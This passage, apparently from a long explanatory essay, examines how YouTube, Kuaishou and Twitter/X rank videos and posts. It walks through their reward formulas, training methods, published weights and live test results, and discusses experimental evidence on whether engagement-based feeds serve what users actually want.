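The relationship may reflect what people use a video for. They might click on a news clip without saving it because they want to see it once, but watch and save a guitar lesson because they plan to return to it. A policy with only the two totals can multiply them, but it can't recover the missing 0.03.

A complete model would need a probability for every combination of responses. With N yes-or-no responses there are 2^N combinations, so 20 responses would need more than a million probabilities. Zhang and colleagues therefore model only selected pairs of responses (20 responses have 190 possible pairs). They give the large model extra outputs for these pairs, such as the chance of both a click and a save. This leaves out patterns that involve three or more responses at once.

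The extra outputs could help in two ways. Learning to predict them might improve the large model's other predictions, even if the policy never receives the new ones. The policy might also make better choices if it does receive them. YouTube tested both possibilities, in experiments that typically had tens of millions of users in each group. These are some of the results:

| Part of YouTube | Extra outputs | Does the policy use them? | Effect | 95% interval |
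|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 10 | Yes | Daily active users +0.17% | +0.01 to +0.32 |
| Notifications | 10 | Yes | Opt-outs −1.05% | −1.84 to −0.26 |
| Home page, first launch | 5 | No | Valued watch time +0.05% | +0.01 to +0.09 |
| Home page, second launch | 7 | No | Valued watch time +0.05% | 0.00 to +0.10 |
| Home page, policy test | 11 | Yes | Home page engagement +0.03% | 0.00 to +0.07 |
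| Home page, policy test | 11 | Yes | Low-quality impressions −0.64% | −0.86 to −0.43 |
| Suggestions beside a video | 4 | No | Valued watch time +0.08% | +0.04 to +0.12 |

The notifications result is probably the most encouraging for users, because YouTube sent 7.21% fewer notifications and still had slightly more daily users. The gains in valued watch time are small, and several intervals nearly reach zero.

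In tests on recorded data before the second home page launch, the model had become 1–2% better at predicting shares and downloads but about 0.5% worse at predicting likes and dislikes. Live measures of engagement and quality still improved. Zhang and colleagues warn that live results "may be difficult to predict" and recommend trying different sets of outputs until one has a substantial effect. This advice is practical, but if engineers try many sets and report only the successful ones, luck will have inflated some of the gains.

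The paper suggests that YouTube might eventually merge the large model and the policy into one. The policy could then use everything the large model had learned, without anyone having to choose pairs. But staff might no longer have separate predictions of clicks and saves to inspect when a recommendation looked wrong.

### Who chooses the reward

YouTube's staff no longer have to decide how much a predicted like should add to a video's score. They decide what earns a reward and which secondary goals to protect, and they tune the reward and constraint settings in live experiments. If they define satisfaction badly, a better learning method will produce rankings that fit the bad definition more closely.

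YouTube also decides when to correct viewers' ratings. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation*, report that people tend to rate familiar content higher, so models trained on those ratings favour it too. YouTube now divides each predicted rating by the average prediction for videos that are equally familiar to the viewer. If predictions average 0.9 for familiar videos and 0.7 for unfamiliar ones, a familiar video predicted at 0.90 scores 1.00, while an unfamiliar one predicted at 0.77 scores 1.10 and moves ahead.

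The correction treats the higher ratings as a bias, but people may rate a channel highly and watch it often because they like it more than others. The division could then remove some differences in ratings that reflect satisfaction. YouTube had reason to want more variety and more exposure for new creators, but it could not determine from the ratings alone how much of either to have.

AI systems have begun to write parts of the reward. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built on Google's Gemini models that search YouTube's logs for patterns, propose changes to the ranking model and run the experiments. One agent added a factor to the reward for whether a viewer is actively engaging with content, and the main metric for YouTube as a whole rose by 0.05% (interval 0.02% to 0.08%). Another change adjusted four settings of the reward and had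 a similar effect. Staff had tried for months to find settings that improved both YouTube as a whole and the page in question, without success, and the agents found them in two weeks.

An agent can't use prediction error to decide which reward is better. A model that predicts only clicks will make smaller errors than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction, because its task is easier. Wang and colleagues therefore judge proposed rewards on recorded data by other measures, such as how well the resulting scores match long watches, before testing them live. Judging rewards this way could favour those that increase engagement, and a live test will reveal this only if its metrics measure something better than engagement.

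People still choose those metrics, rank them by importance and set the guardrails. They also give the agents an initial research idea and review the results. A separate study, *AutoRSE* (2026), found that agents could improve recommenders on their own, but mostly through engineering refinements and rarely by changing the core algorithm.

Outsiders can't examine most of these choices. Zhang and colleagues warn that the metrics they used may be proprietary variants of the ones they name. Wang and colleagues publish the form of the reward that their agent changed, (factor A + factor B) × expression C, but not what A, B and C are. The agent multiplied this reward by a new factor.

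## Kuaishou's replacement of hand-written formulas

Kuaishou is a Chinese short-video app. Its videos fill the screen and play automatically, and viewers swipe to reach the next one. Kuaishou (2026) reported 417.3 million daily users for the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier, the average daily user spent 134 minutes a day on the app, according to Quartr's *Kuaishou Technology (1024) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026).

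In 2022, Kuaishou's engineers corrected a bias in how they predicted watch time. In 2025, they reported that a neural network had replaced the hand-written formula that combined their predictions into a final score.

### Why long videos had an advantage

People tend to watch long videos for more seconds than short ones, even when they like both equally. A video's length also affects how often the system shows it, because a recommender built to increase watch time favours long videos. Those extra showings become training data, which makes the recommender favour long videos even more. Zhan and colleagues separate the two effects so that they can remove the second and keep the first, which a good prediction of watch time should include.

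Ordinary training makes the problem worse because it squares the errors. If a model's predictions are off by a tenth of each video's length, the error is 1 second for a 10-second video and 6 seconds for a 60-second one. The squared errors are 1 and 36, so training concentrates on the long video.

YouTube's odds method also gives long views more weight, but it works only if clicks are rare. Kuaishou has no clicks, so its engineers adapted the method by counting a view as positive if it lasted longer than 60% of all views. That makes 40% of views positive, so the odds are about 67% too high, compared with about 1% on YouTube. The engineers can correct this by also predicting the chance that a view passes the cut-off. Even then, the method leaves out the time spent on views below the cut-off.

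### Predicting a rank instead of seconds

The 2022 correction, called D2Q, sorts past views into groups by video length, with the same number of views in each group. It then replaces each watch time with a rank, the share of views in the group that lasted no longer. A single model learns to predict this rank for any viewer and video, and the system converts the predicted rank to seconds using the watch times in the video's group.

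Here are invented figures for two groups:

| Rank within the group | 10-second videos | 60-second videos |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 0.4 | 5 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 0.6 | 8 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 0.8 | 10 seconds | 45 seconds |

An 8-second view gets a rank of 0.6 if the video is 10 seconds long, but only 0.4 if it is 60 seconds long. The model therefore learns to treat the first view as a sign of more interest than most viewers showed, and the second as a sign of less.

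Suppose the model predicts a rank of 0.8 for a 10-second juggling clip and 0.4 for a 60-second recipe. The table converts these to 10 and 8 seconds, so the clip comes first. If the recipe's predicted rank were 0.6, its estimate would be 20 seconds and it would come first, even though the clip's predicted rank is higher. D2Q doesn't treat short and long videos equally, and Kuaishou didn't intend it to, since the aim was still to increase watch time.

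The conversion can also introduce an error. If a viewer is equally likely to end up at rank 0.2 (3 seconds) or 0.8 (45 seconds) on the recipe, the average rank is 0.5, which corresponds to about 14 seconds. But the average watch time is (3 + 45) / 2 = 24 seconds.

Zhan and colleagues tested the method on about 135 million recorded views. A model that predicted seconds directly put 68.4% of pairs of views in the right order, the adapted YouTube method 69.4%, and D2Q with 30 groups about 71.5%. D2Q with all videos in one group reached 70.8%, so most of the improvement came from predicting ranks. Grouping by length mattered more for the size of the errors. Compared with direct prediction, the average error was 29% larger with one group and 6% smaller with the best 30-group version. Results got worse beyond 30 groups because each group had too few views for a reliable conversion table.

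In a live test, D2Q raised watch time by 0.746% compared with direct prediction, and the adapted YouTube method raised it by 0.184%. A typical improvement at Kuaishou is about 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly. Each group had more than 15 million users, so the gain in watch time is well established. But the test lasted only 24 hours, which is too short to tell whether the drift towards long videos had stopped.

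### What a single watch-time estimate leaves out

Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *DADF*, later found another error in watch-time predictions. A predictor in live use overestimated short views and underestimated long ones, even among videos of similar length. Some of this error is unavoidable, because a model can't predict interruptions such as a doorbell ringing. To correct the predictable part, they left the predictor unchanged and trained a second model to produce a multiplier for each estimate. If the predictor gives 10 seconds and the second model gives a factor of 1.3, the new estimate is 13 seconds. In a seven-day test in the full ranking stage, average time per device rose by 0.649%.

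Even an accurate estimate of average watch time can leave out differences that matter for ranking. For example, two 20-second videos both have an expected watch time of 10 seconds if everyone watches half of the first, while half the viewers of the second leave immediately and the rest finish it. A platform might want to treat these videos differently.

*Beyond a Scalar* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes predicting the chances of four outcomes: leaving early, stopping partway, roughly finishing, and playing for more than 110% of the video's length. The ranking model then receives a 27-number summary instead of a single number. On public data from Kuaishou and WeChat, the whole system predicted watch time with smaller errors than nine other methods.

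The longer summary itself seems to help only a little. Giving the same ranking model the summary, rather than just the average and its ratio to the video's length, reduced the error by 2% on one dataset and by less than 1% on the other two. The tests used recorded data, which doesn't show whether someone replayed a video deliberately or it looped while nobody was watching.

### The case for and against a formula

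Watch time is only one of the predictions that Kuaishou has to combine. Its old formula multiplied them:

score = f(θ₁, predicted watch time) × f(θ₂, chance of an effective view) × …

Here f is a simple smooth function, and staff chose the settings θ₁, θ₂ and so on from live results. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that formulas like this are easy to build and adjust, and that people can read them.

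Kuaishou's main objection to hand-written formulas is that they treat everyone alike, while people show satisfaction in different ways. On a normalised scale, new users' follow rate was 0.33, compared with 0.14 for the most active users. People who liked a film or television clip tended to watch it for longer, but with music they were more likely to press "like", follow the creator or save the video. Staff could write separate formulas for music and films, but they could hardly tune one for every kind of user and subject.

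A simple formula also misses complex interactions between signals. A short predicted watch time may be a bad sign for a film clip but not for a joke that the viewer will probably send to a friend. An earlier method, IntEL, used a model to choose the weights but still put them into a weighted sum, so it had the same limitation.

### How EMER learns to rank

Kuaishou's replacement, EMER (End-to-end Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking), is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in large language models. It scores all the candidates for one request together, about 500 videos. For each predicted response, it also receives the video's rank among the candidates, divided by the number of candidates. The video with the 25th-highest chance of a like out of 500 gets 25 / 500 = 0.05. EMER can therefore treat a 4% chance of a like differently depending on whether the other candidates have 1% or 10%.

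#### Training without a correct answer

A model that predicts clicks can learn from records of who clicked. Kuaishou has no equivalent record of who was satisfied, and each kind of behaviour reflects satisfaction only in part. EMER therefore learns by comparing videos that the same person saw in one request. It assumes that a video with several positive responses is better than one with a single response, which is better than one with none.

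If someone likes and shares a cookery lesson, likes a joke and swipes past a news clip, the lesson should rank above the joke and the joke above the clip. For each such pair, training tries to reduce

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)) )

where s₁ is the score of the preferred video and s₂ is the score of the other. If the lesson scores 2 and the joke scores 1, the loss is 0.31. With the scores the other way round it is 1.31, so training would push the lesson up and the joke down.

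Comparing videos within one request helps with viewers who share everything, like the one in YouTube's example, because their shares count equally for both videos in every pair. But counting responses is a crude way to measure satisfaction, because a friend's mediocre clip that gets a polite like and a share outranks a documentary that someone watched to the end without pressing anything.

People respond only to videos they have seen, and they seldom respond at all. EMER therefore also learns from the predictions, which exist for all 500 candidates. For each predicted response, training rewards the final scores for following the same order as the predictions:

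total loss = loss from real responses + (1/N) · Σ w · (loss for each predicted response)

N is the number of predicted responses and w is the weight on each. Removing the predicted responses did more harm than removing the real ones. EMER therefore learns in large part to match the predictions of Kuaishou's other models, including their errors.

#### Weights that adjust during training

The predictions often conflict, so the weights still matter. EMER calculates them for each request by comparing the version that is serving users with the newly trained one:

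w = (old version's result on a signal) / (new version's result on that signal)

The result is high if the videos at the top of the list have high predicted values for that signal. Suppose the result for likes falls from 0.50 to 0.40, while the result for watch time rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The weight on likes becomes 1.25 and the weight on watch time becomes 0.91, so likes have more influence on training.

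He and colleagues also tested a version with fixed weights. It raised watch time by 1.69% compared with the old formula, slightly more than EMER did, but comments fell by 7.4% and shares by 8.1%. They report that EMER beat every set of weights they tuned by hand.

Staff still choose which predictions the method uses. He and colleagues analyse eight, four about watching and four about interactions such as likes. Adding another about watching would probably shift the balance towards watch time. The method also compares each version only with the one before it, so small losses could add up over many updates. YouTube's learned ranker has a fixed minimum for each secondary goal to guard against this.

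#### Live results

Kuaishou tested EMER against the formula in two of the main parts of its app:

| Measure | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +1.392% | +1.199% |
| Seven-day user lifetime | +0.196% | +0.133% |
| Watch time | +1.542% | +2.283% |
| Likes | +0.435% | −0.270% |
| Follows | +0.212% | +0.381% |
| Comments | +0.695% | +0.643% |
| Shares | +0.330% | +1.038% |

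For someone who spends 134 minutes a day on Kuaishou, 1.39% of that time is nearly two minutes. Seven-day user lifetime, a measure of retention, is usually the number of days in a week on which someone uses an app. If Kuaishou defines it this way and the average is five days, a 0.196% rise is about one extra day of use per week among every 100 users.

Scoring each video separately, without comparing the candidates, produced a smaller gain in app time, 1.09%, and reduced likes by 1.7%. The comparisons seem to have been worthwhile, though this version also left out the transformer.

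### Why interactions fell when the predictions improved

While developing EMER, the engineers kept finding that a new model did better on recorded data for both watch time and interactions, but that interactions fell in live use.

He and colleagues explain this with a viewer who has 20 seconds to spend and three candidate videos:

| Video | Expected watch time | Chance of an interaction | Chance per second |
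|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 seconds | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| B | 10 seconds | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| C | 5 seconds | 0.4 | 0.08 |

Ranking by the chance of an interaction puts A first. A takes all 20 seconds and produces 0.8 expected interactions. Ranking by the chance per second puts C first and B second. Together they produce 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 expected interactions in 15 seconds, which leaves 5 seconds for part of A. The tests on recorded data had rewarded the model for choosing videos like A.

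Kuaishou therefore divided each predicted interaction by the predicted watch time and used the result to train and evaluate EMER. In the table below, agreement measures how closely the final ranking follows the order of the predictions. A random order would score 0.5.

| Measure | Old formula | EMER without the division | EMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with predicted likes | 0.556 | 0.678 | 0.706 |
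| Agreement with predicted likes per unit of time | 0.555 | 0.516 | 0.567 |
| Likes in live use | baseline | −1.6% | +0.4% |
| Follows in live use | baseline | −7.9% | +0.2% |
| Shares in live use | baseline | −10.8% | +0.3% |

The version without the division scored much better than the formula on the usual measure, but the new measure correctly showed that it would do worse. The same was true for follows, comments and shares, which is good evidence that time was causing the mismatch.

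The explanation assumes that a viewer has a fixed amount of time, though Kuaishou also wants people to stay longer. Dividing by time also favours short videos. A 5-second joke with a 5% chance of a like scores 1% per second, while a 60-second lesson with a 30% chance scores 0.5%, so the lesson ranks lower despite being six times as likely to earn a like. Watch time favours long videos, so the final mix depends on how training balances the two measures.

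### When the signals disagree

A year after EMER, another Kuaishou team argued in *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) that EMER's training labels were biased measures of satisfaction. They noted that likes, watch time and the other signals each capture only part of what people think, and often contradict one another. EMER gives each video one score and cannot record conflicts between the signals.

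Their method, UAME, gives each video two numbers, a predicted satisfaction μ and an uncertainty σ². The probability that video 1 should rank above video 2 is

P(1 above 2) = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) )

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, as in the model of clicks and likes in the TikTok section. If μ is 1.0 for one video and 0.5 for the other, and σ² is 0.125 for both, the probability is Φ(1), or 84%. If σ² is 0.5 for both, it falls to Φ(0.5), or 69%.

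If a video ranks near the top for watch time but near the bottom for likes, no value of μ can fit both signals, so training raises σ² instead. An extra term in the loss makes σ² larger for videos whose positions vary more between signals. Another term penalises large values of σ², since otherwise the model could assign high uncertainty to every video without learning an order.

UAME then adds up the two uncertainties in each pair and uses the total, U, to decide how much the pair counts in training:

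weight = 2 × (U − smallest U) / (largest U − smallest U)

The most uncertain pair in a batch has a weight of 2 and the least uncertain has a weight of 0. When the model ranks videos for users, it ignores σ² and sorts by μ, so the method adds no delay.

Noisy signals usually get less weight, as *Choosing the Right Weights* recommends, but UAME gives more weight to pairs whose signals conflict. Shao and colleagues argue that easy pairs would otherwise dominate training, although the ranking depends heavily on the difficult ones. That is reasonable, but giving a disputed pair more weight doesn't determine which of its signals the model should follow.

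To check whether uncertainty reflects bias, Kuaishou compared the signals with users' answers to a satisfaction survey. Across 3 million samples, uncertainty had a correlation of 0.65 with the gap between the survey's order and the average of the signals. Part of this correlation follows from how uncertainty is defined. If half the signals favour each video, their average is 0.5, which is 0.5 away from the survey's answer whether that is 0 or 1. But an even split can't explain why uncertainty was highest where the gap was largest.

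In a seven-day live test, adding UAME to EMER raised time in the app by 0.050%, or about four seconds a day for the average user. Seven-day user lifetime rose by 0.009%, likes by 0.939% and shares by 1.325%.

The best evidence about satisfaction comes from a test on recorded data. Shao and colleagues added UAME to a ranker that already learned from surveys, and the ranker's score for putting a video that satisfied the user in first place rose from 48.5% to 53.1%. They do not report survey answers from the live tests.

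### Whether time in the app can confirm satisfaction

He and colleagues present the rise in app time as evidence of greater satisfaction, but EMER learned partly from watch time and predictions of it. The rise shows that the training worked, even if watch time was a poor training target. Seven-day user lifetime is a somewhat better check because EMER did not train on it directly, though people may still return to an app out of habit.

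Kuaishou has since tried surveying users. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey below a video that asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers the answers satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain. Kuaishou shows it on about 0.5% of views, and users click on fewer than 2% of those surveys, so the company has at most one answer for every 10,000 views.

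There are so few survey answers that the behavioural data would outweigh them in ordinary training. Li and colleagues therefore gave the survey its own small set of adjustable numbers, which behavioural data can't change. An additional loss pushes the main ranking towards the order that the survey answers imply.

During a seven-day test in two parts of the app, this ranker raised time spent in the app by 0.401% and 0.344%. Satisfied answers rose by 0.929% and 0.531%, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.652% and 1.129%. Time and reported satisfaction can therefore improve together, at least when a ranker learns from both.

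That is weaker support for using time alone. The survey appears only after someone has watched for 7 seconds or reached the middle of the video, so it misses many people who disliked the video enough to leave at once. Li and colleagues checked the survey by showing that people who chose "satisfied" also watched and interacted more than they usually did. But they had introduced the survey because behaviour was an unreliable guide, so this agreement is only limited evidence that the survey is accurate.

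A better test would be a change that makes people more satisfied but less inclined to stay, or the reverse.

The time people spend on an app also depends on what else they could be doing. In the third quarter of 2026, the average time each daily user spent on Kuaishou was lower than a year earlier, which Kuaishou blamed on competition. This decline is consistent with the gains from EMER and the other rankers, because both groups in an A/B test face the same competitors. But if a rival app can reduce the time people spend on Kuaishou without Kuaishou's videos getting any worse, a change in that time doesn't reliably show what people think of the videos.

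In the same results, Kuaishou described its newest system, GoalRank, which arranges several short videos together to improve the overall viewing experience. The benefit Kuaishou reported was an increase in the time people spent watching.

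## The published ranking rule of Twitter and X

On 31 March 2023 Twitter published much of the code behind its default feed, For You, along with the weights in the feed's ranking formula. Elon Musk had bought the company five months earlier and would soon rename it X. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) quotes his promise that anyone could now determine, "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". People could use the weights to calculate a score by hand, but only if they already knew what the model predicted.

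### The 2023 weights

For each request, Twitter picked about 1,500 posts out of hundreds of millions. On average, half came from accounts the user followed. A neural network then predicted ten kinds of response to each post, and the post's score was a weighted sum of those predictions.

The table scores one invented post, an attack on a politician's speech. The weights come from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, and most of the definitions come from Social Media Today.

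| Predicted response | Weight | Probability | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 3% | 0.405 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | 0.2% | 0.150 |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply to a post | 12 | 0.5% | 0.060 |
| Open the conversation and like or reply | 11 | 2% | 0.220 |
| Open the conversation and stay for two minutes | 10 | 3% | 0.300 |
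| Watch half of the video | 0.005 | 0% | 0 |
| Mute, block or ask to see less | −74 | 0.4% | −0.296 |
| Report | −369 | 0.02% | −0.074 |
| Total | | | 0.835 |

A like is the most probable response, but it adds only 0.05 points. Nearly all of the score comes from replies and from people opening the conversation, and the formula counts an insult as a reply, just as Facebook's counted it as a comment. The penalties for mutes, blocks and similar responses work against this. If the chance of such a response doubled to 0.8%, the post would lose another 0.296 points, and its chance of a like would have to rise by 59 percentage points to make up the loss.

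Twitter also multiplied the scores of posts by authors who paid for a Blue subscription, by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. If a subscriber had written this post, it would score 3.34 for followers and 1.67 for others. Its audience wouldn't necessarily grow by the same factors, because that also depends on which other posts are competing for each reader's attention and how the first readers respond.

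### What the code left out

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Arvind Narayanan considers the formula the most important part of the release but points out that it wasn't in the code. Twitter stored the weights separately because staff changed them often, so it had to publish them in an accompanying file. Twitter replaced the published weights soon after the release, explaining that they dated from before Musk took over.

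The probabilities in the table are invented because Twitter did not release the trained model that produces the real ones, or the records of users' behaviour it used to train the model. Narayanan thinks privacy rules out releasing either. He adds that the data matters much more than the code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of data.

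Even the trained model would not be enough to predict which posts spread. CSMaP explains that people's responses to a new post come to dominate the predictions about it. Two identical posts could therefore get very different audiences if one reached more talkative people first. Researchers could study this by collecting large numbers of posts and responses, but Twitter had just raised the price of that data to about $500,000 a year.

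The next major update, in September 2025, disclosed less about the formula. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through about 615,000 lines of code. They found 13 places where working code depended on a model, list or setting that X had withheld. These included the 30 ranking weights, all published as 0.0. Every post would score zero with those weights, so X must have set the real ones elsewhere.

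The multipliers for paying subscribers had gone, or survived only in code that no longer ran, but the prediction model still received each author's subscription status as an input. It could have learned to favour subscribers, penalise them or ignore their status, and the code doesn't show which. Anyone could read the size of the subscribers' advantage in 2023, but by 2025 the only way to measure any advantage would have been to run the trained model with the subscription switched on and off.

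### The 2026 release

X published a rewritten system on 20 January 2026, according to *X's algorithm source code drops* (PPC Land, 2026). In the documentation, quoted in helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, X said it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is an input that staff design, such as a score for an author's reputation. The new model, Phoenix, learns from users' past interactions instead. It is a transformer adapted from Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's company xAI.

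The ranking rule still uses a weighted sum, even without the designed inputs. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* describes a model that predicts the probability of each response and a final score that combines the predictions with weights. X did not publish the weights in January.

Some critics thought the new design made hand-written rules less important. *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that Musk would not need to have his politics written into the code if the model had learned that anger keeps people on the platform. That is plausible, but no one can confirm it from the code, because what the model has learned depends on its training data.

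X published the weights after all on 13 August. Antipov (2026) lists many of them in the Russian article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like").

| Predicted response | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost (formerly retweet) | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Quote in a new post | not predicted | 5 |
| Send in a private message | not predicted | 5 |
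| Follow the author | not predicted | 4 |
| Copy the link to share it | not predicted | 20 |
| "Not interested" | part of −74 | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | part of −74 | −58.8 |
| Block the author | part of −74 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

#### Reading the weights

Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will respond, not the number of people who already have. Many people instead divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. X added a note to the code the next day to correct them. X said that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a typical post has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.005% chance of a report, the chance of a like adds 0.025 points to its score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.012.

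Each weight therefore both compensates for how rare a response is and reflects how much X wants to encourage or prevent it. Nobody can separate these two factors without knowing the average probabilities, so the table doesn't show that X values a copied link 40 times as much as a like. The balance would also shift if reports became more common, as it did with comments in the example of the lecture and the quarrel.

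The change in the reply weight is also hard to interpret, because the weight fell for most posts but rose for some. The base weight fell from 27 times the weight of a like to ten times, which suggests a move away from rewarding arguments. However, JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, found a bonus of 15 on the reply weight for original posts when the author and viewer follow each other. A 3% chance of a reply adds 0.60 points to those posts and 0.15 to most others, compared with 0.41 for any post in 2023.

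#### Adjustments after the sum

X changes the scores again after adding up the predictions. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, and does the same to replies and reposts from accounts they do follow. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later ones keep less, but never below 25%. X can also lift one little-seen post by a small author to around fifteenth place. A last step rearranges the posts so that similar ones are less likely to appear together.

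People chose all of these numbers. X removed hand-made rules from the model's inputs but still uses such rules to decide what to do with the model's predictions.

The August release was also easier to test. X's head of product, Keith Coleman, said outsiders could run parts of the system, including the ranker, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X supplied artificial data and scaled-down models for this, which help outsiders study how the program works but can't reproduce a real person's feed. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, so that spammers could not learn to avoid them. Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it published.

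### Would different weights reduce misinformation?

Published weights let researchers simulate alternative ranking rules. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt the 2023 system and calibrated it with posts from the 2024 US election. They could not check every claim, so they classified each post by the credibility of the websites it linked to.

One objection to adding weighted probabilities is that a high chance of one response can make up for a low chance of another. With the 2026 weights, a post with a 50% chance of a like and no chance of a reply scores 0.25, the same as a post with a 5% chance of a reply and no chance of a like. This helps posts that get quick reactions but little discussion. Among election posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of responses to posts linking to low-credibility sites and 46.4% of responses to posts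 linking to high-credibility sites.

In the simulation, changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility posts and sometimes increased it. Adding a threshold, however, moved exposure away from these posts without reducing total engagement. If a post's predicted replies and quotes fell below a set level, the system scaled down its whole score, regardless of its predicted likes.

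The result is a good reason to test a threshold on real users, but it doesn't justify expecting the same outcome. Li and Gao classify replies and quotes as thoughtful responses because they take more effort than a like, but typing an insult also takes effort. If X required replies before a post could spread, people who wanted to spread false claims would have a reason to start arguments about them.

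### What the feed showed people

Smitha Milli, who co-wrote *Choosing the Right Weights*, and colleagues tested whether Twitter's feed made people angrier, which can't be determined by reading code. They ran the test in February 2023, the month before Twitter published its code, and did not need the company's cooperation.

The participants were 806 active Twitter users in the United States, recruited through an online site for paid tasks. Some took part more than once, for a total of 1,730 sessions. In each session, a browser extension collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown the person and the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about the posts in a random order. Because each person judged both feeds, differences between people could not explain the results.

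The table gives the effects in standard deviations. A positive number means the measure was higher for the algorithm's posts than for the newest ones.

| Measure | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
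| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such posts (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such posts (political posts) | −0.18 |

Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% of the newest political posts.

The last two rows matter most for choosing a ranking rule. The algorithm had thousands of details about each user and could choose posts from the whole service, yet people only slightly preferred its selection to a chronological list. For political posts, they preferred the chronological list. High predicted engagement was therefore a poor guide to which political posts people wanted.

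Under the algorithm, the share of political posts from the other side rose from 11% to 16%, while the share from the reader's own side rose only from 48% to 50%. There was therefore no sign of a filter bubble, but many of the additional posts from the other side may have made that side look worse.

The experiment is strong evidence about the feed as a whole, but it can't show how much the weights contributed. The chronological feed contained only posts from accounts that people followed, while roughly half of the posts in For You came from other accounts. Some of the extra anger may have come from the choice of candidates rather than from how Twitter ranked them. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than American adults in general. They gave their opinion of the other side right after reading each post, so the experiment doesn't show whether the feeling lasted.

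### Ranking by stated preference

If ranking by engagement selects posts that people don't want, one alternative is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues tried this with their survey answers. They scored each post 1 if the reader wanted to see posts like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader didn't want to see posts like it. For each reader, they then built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty posts that person had rated, breaking ties at random.

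The new feed contained less anger and partisan hostility than the algorithm's, and its posts made people happier. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing posts by people on the other political side. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side but about as much towards the other.

A feed ranked by users' stated preferences follows their answers faithfully, and they may well enjoy it more. Whether it is better depends on whether a recommender should also expose people to opponents or discourage contempt for them. Asking users what they want to see doesn't answer that question. Ranking by stated preference replaces one judgement about what matters with another, and it may strengthen echo chambers.

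A small change in how ties were broken avoided much of the harm. When several posts had the same score, the researchers chose those without hostility to the other side, instead of choosing at random. The resulting feed satisfied people's stated preferences just as well, contained much less divisive content and did not reinforce echo chambers. Ties are common when there are only three possible answers, so the tie-break could affect many of the choices. A finer scale would produce fewer ties, and someone would have to decide how much satisfaction to give up for less hostility.

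In the test, the engagement algorithm had already picked about half of the available posts, so polite posts from opponents may have been scarce. A platform could search a much larger pool, but it would have to predict most of the answers, as YouTube does with its surveys.

Asking users about their general values instead of individual posts leads to a similar difficulty. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which 715 X users answered a survey about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. For You was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers built a browser extension that re-ranks the feed by a person's stated values, but the study's first author, Ziv Epstein, warned that it could produce feeds that mostly echo personal tastes.

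### Turning the algorithm on and off

Testing whether the feed has lasting effects on opinions requires changing what people see for longer than a single session. In a 2023 experiment published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier, Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. The researchers, who worked independently of X, surveyed the users before and after and used a browser extension to record what the feeds contained.

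Nature Asia (2026) reports that turning the algorithm on made people use X more and made their policy priorities more conservative. They also became more likely to follow conservative political activists. Turning it off had little effect on people's opinions or on which accounts they followed.

The accounts people followed may explain the difference. Someone who starts following an activist because of the algorithm will still see that activist's posts in a chronological feed, so turning the algorithm off doesn't restore the feed they would have had without it.

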